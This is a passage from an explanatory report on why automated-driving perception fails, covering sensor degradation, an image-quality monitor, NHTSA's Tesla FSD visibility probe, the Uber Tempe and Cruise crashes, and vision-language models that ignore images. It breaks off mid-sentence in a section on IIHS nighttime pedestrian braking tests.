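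Fog hardly weakens radar, but reflections off metal can produce false detections. If a car is 30 metres ahead and a steel barrier runs parallel to the road, 4 metres to the right, some of the radar signal travels to the car and back by way of the barrier, which acts as a mirror. The radar then records a second car 31 metres away and 8 metres to the right, on the far side of the barrier. Engineers call this false car a ghost target and the indirect route multipath. The ghost adds false information to the record but doesn't necessarily remove any true information. An ideal observer who could locate the barrier in the record would recognise the ghost because it copies every movement of the real car.

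The effect of dirt depends on where it sits. A speck on the front of the lens is too far out of focus to have an outline in the image, but a speck one millimetre across blocks about a ninth of the light entering a three-millimetre lens opening. A lump of mud wider than the opening hides whatever lies behind it. Raindrops bend the light and smear the scene, while dust on the sensor chip leaves small dark spots in the same place in every image. Mud on a lidar's window creates a blind sector, and mud on a radar's cover weakens the signal.

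### Worn parts, tilted cameras and stale images

Glare may last a few seconds, whereas damage inside a sensor usually stays or gets worse. A dead pixel has the same value in every image. A few dead pixels do little harm, because the neighbouring pixels record almost the same spot, but they could matter when a distant pedestrian covers only two pixels. Strong laser light, for instance from a lidar, can destroy pixels. A cracked lens affects a larger part of the image.

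A lidar's laser loses power with age. The echo from a surface larger than the beam weakens with the square of the distance, so a laser at half power can detect such a surface only 71% as far away. Wear in a rotating scanner narrows the field of view and lowers the resolution, and failing timing electronics can drop whole frames. Radars have fewer moving parts, but a weak amplifier shortens their range and broken antenna elements make their direction measurements less accurate. Possenti and colleagues found much less research on radar hardware than on cameras and lidars.

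A camera that produces a clear image can still cause an error if it no longer points in the direction the software is calibrated for. Software can estimate a pedestrian's distance from a single camera by measuring how far below the horizon her feet appear. If the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and she is 40 metres away, the angle is 2.0 degrees. If vibration or heat has tipped the camera forward by half a degree and the software still uses the old calibration, it measures 1.5 degrees and estimates her distance as 53 metres, so the planner brakes too late.

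The tilted camera, like the upside-down one, usually causes a misreading. The edges of a straight road still appear to meet at the horizon, so an ideal observer could work out the tilt and correct the distance. If the image shows no road edges, horizon or other clue to the tilt, the information needed for that correction is missing.

Software in the sensor can spoil data that the optics and the chip captured well. In a car travelling at 50 km/h, an image that arrives 0.3 seconds late shows the view from 4.2 metres further back. A frozen camera is worse, because it keeps delivering its last stored image. Every copy is sharp and well exposed, but a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb after the freeze is not in any of them, so better interpretation of the images would not reveal her. The freeze is easy to detect, because noise makes two genuine exposures differ in at least a few pixels. Several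 identical images in a row almost certainly mean that the camera has frozen.

Low sun on a dusty windscreen is an example of a synergistic fault. On a dull day the dust is barely visible, and through clean glass the sun might saturate only a small part of the image. Together, the sun lights up the whole film of dust, which can hide the road. Possenti and colleagues include such combinations in their catalogue, which they also used to build a tool that adds faults to recorded sensor data.

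### Detecting poor input

The glare erased the woman on the crossing from the image, but the glare itself was visible. A monitor can therefore have enough information to raise an alarm even when the detector has too little to find a pedestrian. The monitor could make the car slow down, switch to another sensor or ask the driver to take over.

In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed a monitor that makes a pedestrian detector more cautious. It starts with twelve measures of an image, none of which requires a clean version for comparison: brightness, contrast, sharpness, saturation, colourfulness, the skewness of the pixel values, the shares of overexposed and underexposed pixels, two figures related to the signal-to-noise ratio, and two properties of the image's frequency spectrum.

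A density model then estimates how common this combination of measures is among the training images. For this Kees and colleagues use a normalizing flow, a reversible neural network that converts the twelve numbers into twelve others. Training adjusts it until the converted values of the training images follow a standard bell curve in every dimension. The score of an image is its log-likelihood:

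L = log |det ∇η(Φ)| − ½ ‖η(Φ)‖² − (d/2) log 2π

Φ is the list of measures, η is the flow and d is 12. The first term corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around Φ. The middle term lowers the score of images that the flow places far from the centre of the bell curve, and the last term is a constant. Kees and colleagues trained the model on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images from the United States.

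Kees and colleagues tested the score on five images, which they corrupted with darkness, noise, simulated dirt, blur, lens flare and a rolling-shutter error that shifts the rows of the image sideways. They used ten levels of intensity and repeated the procedure ten times. The score detected all six kinds of corruption, some much sooner than others. When they replaced the twelve measures with internal features of ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, they could not reliably detect any of the six. Their explanation is that such features represent the content of an image and ignore small changes in its appearance. Giving the same answer in bright and dim light helps a network recognise pedestrians, but it also means that its features carry little information about the lighting.

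Five artificially damaged images are a small test. A more basic limitation is that the score measures how closely an image resembles the training images, which does not guarantee that the image contains enough information. Kees and colleagues also scored 100 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Nothing like fog or dirt obscured the view in these images, yet their scores hardly overlapped with those of real BDD100K images. A low score can therefore mean that an image has lost information, or only that it looks unusual and the network may misread it. Conversely, a model trained on many foggy images could give a high score to a foggy image in which a pedestrian is no longer visible.

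### Lowering the threshold

The monitor lowers the detector's confidence threshold when an image has a low score. The rule is

threshold = ½ tanh(α(L − τ)) + ½

with α = 0.15, τ = 33 and an upper limit of 0.7. An image with a score of 36 or more gets the full 0.7. At a score of 33 the threshold is 0.5, at 28 it is 0.18 and at 23 it is 0.05.

Kees and colleagues tried the rule on two pedestrian detectors of different design, YOLOv11 and DETR, and compared it with a fixed threshold of 0.7. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real pedestrians. Both are averages per image:

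| Detector | Recall, fixed threshold | Recall, adjusted | Precision, fixed threshold | Precision, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

For YOLO, recall rose in 377 images, while precision fell in 25 and rose in two. That seems a worthwhile trade-off for a car, since Kees and colleagues regard a missed pedestrian as more serious than a false alarm. They add that another sensor can check a detection, but nothing prompts a check for a pedestrian the detector missed. Even the adjusted YOLO missed more than half of the pedestrians in an average image. DETR found more of them, but almost two thirds of its detections were false with either threshold.

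The network had already identified every additional pedestrian detected this way as a candidate, with a confidence below 0.7. The images therefore contained some evidence of these people, but the fixed threshold discarded it. The experiment does not show why the remaining pedestrians were missed. They may not have been visible in the images, or the network may not have recognised them.

It is also hard to tell how much the monitor contributed, because a lower fixed threshold, say 0.5 for every image, would have raised recall too, and the comparison includes only a fixed threshold of 0.7. Since τ is roughly the median score of the training images, about half of them would get a threshold below 0.5, so the system becomes more cautious on many ordinary images.

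Kees and colleagues point out that on a completely corrupted image, the rule would make the detector report a pedestrian every time, and the car would never drive. They measured quality only over the whole image, and suggest that local quality may matter more for detecting pedestrians. Glare that covers only the crossing might barely change the image's average brightness or contrast. A frozen image would pass all twelve tests, because each repeated frame has the same quality as the original.

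### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency for vehicle safety, has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system detects poor input in time. FSD drives the car under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

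FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. This software became the focus of the case. In 2024 NHTSA had described the problem broadly as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but in March 2026 it described a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

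By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one and another that injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the results of the first phase. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. At 110 km/h a car covers 31 metres a second, so a driver who gets one second's notice can do very little. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's answers. These happened in similar surroundings, with a late warning or none, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

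The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

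On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the step that usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In the document that opened this phase, NHTSA put the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million, up from 2.4 million, and said it would analyse six more incidents. It also extended its concern to the warning system "both as originally deployed and later updated", so it does not regard the update as a proven remedy.

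Failing to warn about glare is a different error from failing to detect a car in the glare. A washed-out image usually contains ample evidence of the problem, so a monitor that raises no alarm has probably misread it. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* describes another Tesla case that supports this, an investigation of a function that lets owners move their parked cars by phone. Tesla released six software updates that improved the detection of blocked cameras, as well as firmware updates that reduced missed blockages in wet and snowy conditions. If the updates changed only how the software interpreted the images, the signs of blockage must already have been in the images. NHTSA closed the case, citing few and minor incidents.

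### Tesla's account and the letter of July 2026

Tesla describes the abilities of its cameras much more favourably. In April 2025 it told investors that it had developed a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", that eliminated the loss of performance in glare. On X, the company wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user wrote that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website, however, states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

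The term "direct photon-counting" suggests that the network receives the chip's raw measurements instead of an image that a signal processor has prepared for human viewing. This could well help, because a processor that compresses the range of brightness may merge two slightly different bright tones, while a network that receives the raw values could still use the difference. But a full cell stops counting, and no later step can recover the light that arrives after that. Raw data would also still contain the scattered sunlight and its noise. The claim that photon counting eliminates the degradation therefore needs evidence that the cells rarely fill up in the situations that matter.

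In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, the test results, and a list of the cars and software versions that use it. NHTSA also asks Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. It makes a further request about an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it says appears relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

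NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which its system detects an object and, separately, the maximum distance at which it classifies one. Tesla is to give both distances, and the accuracy of the system's relative speed measurements, for clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. Where the severity of a condition varies, Tesla is to state the measurement conditions, such as the visibility range or fog density. If Tesla has no such measurements, it has to supply comparable data or explain in detail how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions.

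NHTSA asks how long the warning system takes to recognise an obscured area after the area comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. For two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", the agency requests the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust, the thresholds, and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases. Where Tesla has tried to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, NHTSA also asks whether the system now misses more real cases.

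A driver can miss an alarm even when it is correct. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain why and to provide any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. No recall, closure or public reply had come to light by early December. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) treated the investigation as open in October, after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not established that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

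In November Tesla began to distribute version 15 of FSD. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla claims better speed handling in bad weather and a new vision network that improves the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. That figure covers critical interventions in general, not specifically those in glare or fog.

### Lost information or misreading

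NHTSA's published documents do not establish whether the camera images from the nine crashes still contained enough information to find the pedestrian or the vehicle ahead. The agency's definition of reduced visibility applies either way. It covers airborne particles and light sources that the car cannot clear and that keep the system from "properly classifying objects or the pathway ahead". This includes dust that hides a lorry completely, as well as haze in which anyone looking at the image would spot the lorry but the network does not.

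The further crashes in Tesla's answers hint at whether degraded sensing or misreading was to blame. Where FSD lost track of a vehicle, earlier images must have shown it well enough for the network to detect it. If the network receives a sequence, those images belong to the record, as with the child who walked behind the van. An ideal observer would still expect a lorry to be somewhere ahead a second after dust had covered it, so losing it completely that soon would be at least partly a misreading. The longer the dust lasts, the less the earlier images reveal about where the lorry is now. Where FSD never detected the vehicle, either degraded sensing or misreading could be the explanation. NHTSA does not give the number of crashes of each type or the time between the last detection and the impact.

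Tesla's figure of three crashes out of nine is also inconclusive. The update is for recognizing poor visibility, so it might have led to an earlier warning without making the pedestrian or the vehicle any easier to detect. For the other six crashes, it is unclear whether the updated system would still have missed the poor visibility or would have given a warning too late to help.

The distances that NHTSA requested would help determine whether an error comes from the image or the network. Suppose that in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, FSD does not detect a car until it is 30 metres away. By the attenuation law, 41% of the contrast remains at that distance, so the image would probably still contain information about something as large as a car, and the network would be the more likely cause of the error. If FSD detects the car from 90 metres but classifies it only from 40, the image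 must contain evidence of an object over the whole 50 metres in between. A second reader of the image would be needed to determine whether it also contains enough detail to identify the object.

NHTSA has asked for video from each crash, with and without Tesla's annotations. If a person or another network could reliably find the lead vehicle in the unannotated video, without using knowledge of the crash, the original error would have been a misreading. Failing to find it would be weaker evidence that the sensing was degraded, because the stored video may be more compressed than the data the network received. If the network used raw photon counts, the difference could be large, and a blank white patch in the video would not prove that the network's input was blank.

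Photon counting could also help to show where information was lost. If the same network, suitably retrained, detects the vehicle from the raw counts but not from the finished image, the chip had captured the necessary information and the processor had discarded it. That would be degraded sensing that new software can fix. If retraining on the finished images is enough for the network to detect the vehicle, it had misread them. Tesla may have run such comparisons, but it has not published any results for the nine crashes.

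The crash reports manufacturers must file with NHTSA do not necessarily show whether a perceptual error caused a crash. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026), which draws on documents seen by the news site Electrek, describes three other fatal crashes. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was active shortly before each, but withheld the account of what happened, the software version, and whether the road was within the approved operating area. In two cases the Tesla had stopped on a motorway before another vehicle hit it. The public version of the reports is compatible with a false detection that made the car brake, but also with a driver who fell asleep or became ill.

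## Errors from misreading a good sensor record

When a self-driving car's world model omits a pedestrian who appears in a clear image, the cause may be the network's training or the rules that later software applies to the network's output. After collisions in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, investigators published moment-by-moment accounts of the software's output, with some times given to a hundredth of a second.

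### How networks come to misread

A detector whose classes are vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist has no class for a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. If mattresses, ladders and dead animals appear in the training images, annotators leave them unmarked, and the loss function treats those regions as background. This trains the network to report nothing there, and adding more images labelled in the same way only strengthens the effect. If the object resembles one of the detector's classes, the network may assign it to that class instead. For example, detectors tend to classify scooter riders as pedestrians.

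Background is a harder case because it is often real evidence. People are common on crossings and rare on motorways, and an ideal observer would take that into account. Suppose that on motorways, one person-like shape is a person for every 1,000 that are something else, and that a clear image of a woman walking away from her broken-down car favours "person" by 10,000 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of 10 to 1 that she is a person, or a probability of 0.91. A network that extracts less evidence from her appearance, say 100 to 1, ends up with odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of 0.09, and the detector does not report her. On a city street where people and other person-like shapes are equally common, the same network would give 0.99, so a test with mostly city images would not reveal the weakness.

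A network can similarly rely on texture instead of shape. The loss depends only on whether the answer matches the label, so if fabric, skin and hair are enough to recognise most people in the training images, the network need not learn the shape of a body. Such a network might mistake a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus for a pedestrian, and miss someone in a smooth plastic costume. In both images, the outline and surroundings would be enough to identify what is there.

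Most people in street scenes are upright, so the typical rectangle around a pedestrian is tall and narrow. Someone lying on the road fills a low, wide rectangle and may score below the threshold even if every limb is visible. Unusual combinations cause the same problem, as with the man behind the plywood. Twenty kinds of clothing, twenty carried objects, ten postures and ten backgrounds make 40,000 combinations, and many of them will appear once or not at all, even in a large data set.

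Wrong labels teach the error directly. If annotators overlook 60% of the people who sit on the kerb, the average loss for these people at an output of q is

−0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.4. A network that fits its training data perfectly will therefore give a seated person a confidence of 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 removes all of them. If the same annotators label the test images, the score looks well calibrated, because four in ten of these answers agree with the labels. The test also registers only 40% of the misses.

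A later processing step may also discard an object that the network detected correctly. Detectors usually propose several overlapping rectangles for each object, and a clean-up step keeps the most confident one and deletes any that overlap it too much. A common limit is one half, measured as the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. If an adult fills 60 by 180 pixels and a child standing in front of him fills 50 by 110 pixels within that rectangle, the overlap is 5,500/10,800, or 0.51, and the software deletes the child's rectangle if it is the less confident of the two. This does little harm while the two stay together, but if the child runs ahead, the tracker has no earlier positions from which to estimate her movement.

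### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the system reported no sensor failures.

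The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recorded data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
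| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
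| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

When the radar first detected her, she was about 107 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 71 km/h. The class "other" meant an unknown object. The system never classified her as a "pedestrian", although that class was available. "Bicycle" was at least partly right. Every class after the first came from the lidar, so the sequence doesn't show how the software interpreted her in the camera images.

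The tracker made these mistakes much worse. Whenever her class changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It relied instead on any "goal" attached to the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an object of class "other", which had no goal, would stay where it was. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but until 1.2 seconds before impact the software predicted that she would either stand still or move along the next lane.

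Even with a correct label, the software might not have predicted that the woman would cross. It gave pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only from their measured speed, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. NTSB writes at one point that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But NTSB also describes the crosswalk rule as applying to the paths of people the software had already recognised, so the rule explains the wrong prediction better than the wrong class. The combination of a person and a bicycle, seen from the side, is a plausible reason for the classifier's inconsistent labels, but NTSB did not establish the cause.

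Uber's braking rules, the last step in the chain, defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the woman was about 22 metres ahead, and stopping short of her would have taken immediate, constant braking at 8.4 m/s². Even reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds at the permitted rate. In an emergency, the software suppressed its braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. After that second, it was designed to brake at the permitted maximum only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Maximum braking would not have prevented this collision, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and it hit her at 63 km/h.

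The speeds that NTSB published can be used to estimate the effect of the tracking rule. When the software changed the woman's class to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, she was about 50 metres ahead. Within Uber's own limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, plus a few more for any delay in the brakes. So even with the wrong label, the car could probably have stopped in time if the software had kept her earlier positions and used them to predict her path across the road.

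Uber later changed these rules. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, could predict pedestrians crossing anywhere, and could brake hard even when that would only soften an impact.

### Whether the Tempe record was good enough

The lidar, which supplies its own light, registered something more than five seconds before the impact. The forward cameras' video shows the woman only about two seconds before it, first her white shoes and then the wheel rims of the bicycle, but this is weak evidence of degraded sensing. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than it appears in the video. Uber also did not restrict its tests to daylight, so an ordinary lit street at night was part of the operational design domain.

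The most direct evidence that the software misread good data comes from a later test, described in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that this version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started to brake more than four seconds before impact. If so, the sensor data was sufficient to classify her correctly, and the software in the car had misread it.

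This result calls for some caution because it comes from Uber's own engineers, who by then knew exactly what had happened. The final report also describes the exercise as a simulation with the known pedestrian positions, so it is unclear whether the new software received the original recordings or a reconstruction. Volvo's own simulation is weaker evidence because it assumed ideal sensors. It found that the factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variants of her walk.

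NTSB's statement of probable cause does not include any of these perceptual errors. NTSB determined that the operator had failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a video, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. NTSB also named three contributing factors at Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the decline in attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

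According to a separate finding, Uber should have anticipated a limitation of the classifier but failed to manage it. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside the crosswalks.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

The software in a Cruise robotaxi recognised a pedestrian correctly for many seconds and then lost track of her. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit the woman and threw her in front of the empty robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 km/h.

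Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. In the redacted analysis that Cruise (2024) released, Exponent found no sensor, hardware or software faults that could have contributed. Before the first impact, the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path.

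The software recognized the woman only intermittently once she was tumbling over the Nissan, a posture that street images rarely contain. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi still braked, because the software had detected occupied space ahead and treated it as a possible person. But the software issued the brake command only 0.25 seconds before contact, and the car had slowed by less than 1 km/h at impact.

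In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety researcher Koopman (2024) writes that the car behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. An ideal observer with the whole sequence would have known that she was still nearby, even while she was hard to make out. Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much this mattered. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane 6.5 metres ahead. But it concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have prevented it. Koopman replies that stopping in time was physically possible and that at least some drivers would have reacted to the earlier impact.

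The dragging is a clearer case, because the record contained several signs of a person under the car. A wide-angle camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes intervened when the front wheel ran over her, and the traction control intervened 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was resisting the car's movement.

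The software classified the collision as a side impact. Its collision detector located impacts using the positions of objects just before contact, which came mainly from lidar. At that moment the car's body hid all of the woman from the lidars except one raised leg. The car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software reject the position. The car finally stopped because a difference in rotation between its wheels triggered a fault response, and the software had still not recognised that a person was trapped.

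Lidar data alone would have been insufficient because the sensors were working but the car's bodywork blocked their view. The car also recorded camera images and the movements of its wheels. Koopman cites remote assistance staff who connected within five seconds and reported a "ped flung onto hood" and audible bumps. They used video and sound from the car, so their report supports treating the error as a misreading.

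A better classifier might not have prevented the dragging. The collision software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, so Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a factor in the car's response. The wrong position led to the wrong manoeuvre. Cruise recalled the software, and the recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. According to the recall notice, the car could try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

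### Answers that ignore the image

Researchers are testing vision-language models for driving. Such a model takes an image and a written question, and writes an answer. An encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question, layer by layer. Because the language model has learned from text which answers are common, it can answer a question about an image without using the image.

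*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark with 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-and-answer pairs on perception, prediction, planning and explanation. It tests vision-language models in 17 settings, including clean images, corrupted images and text alone. The text-only setting is the control, because any accuracy that remains without an image must come from the wording of the question and what the model learned in training.

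*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) summarises DriveBench as showing that models often give plausible answers with no proper basis in the image. In one set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, about 78.6% of the correct answers were "going straight", so a model could score well without any visual input. A model that always gave this answer would be wrong whenever the car turned. Its accuracy would be the same in clear weather, in fog and with no image, so someone who compared only clear weather and fog might call it robust.

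Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on twelve benchmarks while blurring the images step by step. Substantial fractions of the answers stayed the same throughout and still received credit. An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't depend on the detail the blur removed, but the model may still have used the image, since coarse shapes can survive a strong blur.

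Other experiments look inside the model to find out whether it registered the evidence but failed to use it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) uses pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana. In each of seven models, it locates the layer at which the visual answer ("blue") overtakes the habitual one ("yellow"). It then examines the internal values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to that layer. Models that wrongly answered "yellow" had encoded "blue" almost as strongly as those that answered correctly.

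Across 3,451 pairs of model and picture, the strength of the encoded colour predicted which answers would be right only slightly better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.528, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses. They could read the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. To test causation, they swapped internal values between runs, and the answer changed only when the swap included values from the late layers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong, and proposes highlighting that part so the model uses it more.

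*Encoded but Unused* (October 2026) measures the share of errors in which a model encoded sufficient evidence but did not use it successfully. In the remaining errors, the evidence was never encoded. The paper identifies what was encoded by translating the internal values at each layer into words. It concludes that using visual information is the main bottleneck, ahead of representing it. Errors from missing evidence call for a better encoder, while errors from unused evidence call for changes to how the language model finds and uses image data.

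These experiments can identify some misreadings without an ideal observer. A model can't create information about a scene, so if its internal values reveal the colour of a traffic light beyond what the question and general knowledge would suggest, the image must have contained that information. An error in which the model encoded the evidence but didn't use it is therefore a misreading. If the evidence was never encoded, glare may have removed it from the image, or the encoder may have misread a perfect image. The share of errors with encoded but unused evidence is thus a minimum for the share of misreadings.

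This minimum is only as reliable as the method that reads the internal values. A separate program trained to distinguish "blue" from "yellow" has an easier task than a model that must answer any question in free text, and it may pick up traces too faint for the rest of the model to use. Everyday pictures with a single odd colour also differ greatly from a busy junction at night.

### Why confidence scores and novelty detectors miss these errors

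The simplest reason is that an object missing from the detector's list has no confidence score to check. A missed pedestrian may be among the candidates discarded for falling below the threshold, but those candidates also include thousands of shadows, bins and bushes.

When the network does report an object, the softmax function can make a wrong answer look certain. If the network gives a scooter rider raw scores of 5 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background", the softmax share for "pedestrian" is 0.98. Dividing the raw scores by 2 (temperature scaling) lowers that share only to 0.82, which is still far above the usual threshold.

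Good calibration also doesn't show that a model has used the image. A model that gives "going straight" a probability of 0.786 on every DriveBench question of that set, without using any of the images, would be perfectly calibrated there. Confidence is still somewhat informative. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* finds that a model is usually correct when the visual answer scores clearly highest at the final layer. But habit can also give an answer a clear lead, and the score alone doesn't show whether the lead came from the image or from habit.

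A novelty detector is meant to avoid these problems by measuring how far an input lies from the training data, but choosing what to measure is difficult. If the detector scores the whole image, a single object has little effect on the result. For example, a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 90 high covers 0.13% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image. Image-quality monitors will also pass a sharp picture of something strange.

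If the novelty detector instead uses the network's internal features, it can repeat the network's mistakes. For a network that recognises people by fabric and skin, the photograph on the bus has much the same features as a real pedestrian, so the detector classes it as familiar. New combinations of common parts can also be classed as familiar. Errors from wrong labels are even harder to detect, because people sitting on the kerb were in the training data and so are not novel. Several networks trained on these labels would also give the same wrong answer.

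Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when the errors it looks for are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains a dangerous misreading, and the detector catches 90% of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of the other frames. In 100,000 frames, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. A higher alarm threshold would make the car drivable, but the detector would miss more dangerous misreadings.

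Comparing outputs over time can reveal errors that aren't apparent in any single frame. In Tempe, the software repeatedly reclassified one object within about four seconds, even though the object stayed roughly the same size and moved steadily across the road. A monitor could have treated that instability as a warning without identifying the correct class. Disagreement between sensors can also serve as a warning.

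An alarm also has to lead to a suitable response. When Uber's software could not identify an object, it assumed the object was stationary. Cruise's software treated an unidentified object as a possible person and braked, but too late.

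## Borderline cases and how to assign a cause

After the Tempe crash, investigators had a log of the software's output, and Uber could run the sensor data through newer software. Most events leave less evidence. Some events also seem to fit two definitions, for example when an image has been altered but people can still read it.

### Reflective strips on a dummy

Retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints help drivers recognise a moving person at night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested whether the strips also help automatic emergency braking. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports tests of three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had at least one forward camera, and two also had radar. Each car approached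 a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed in front of it.

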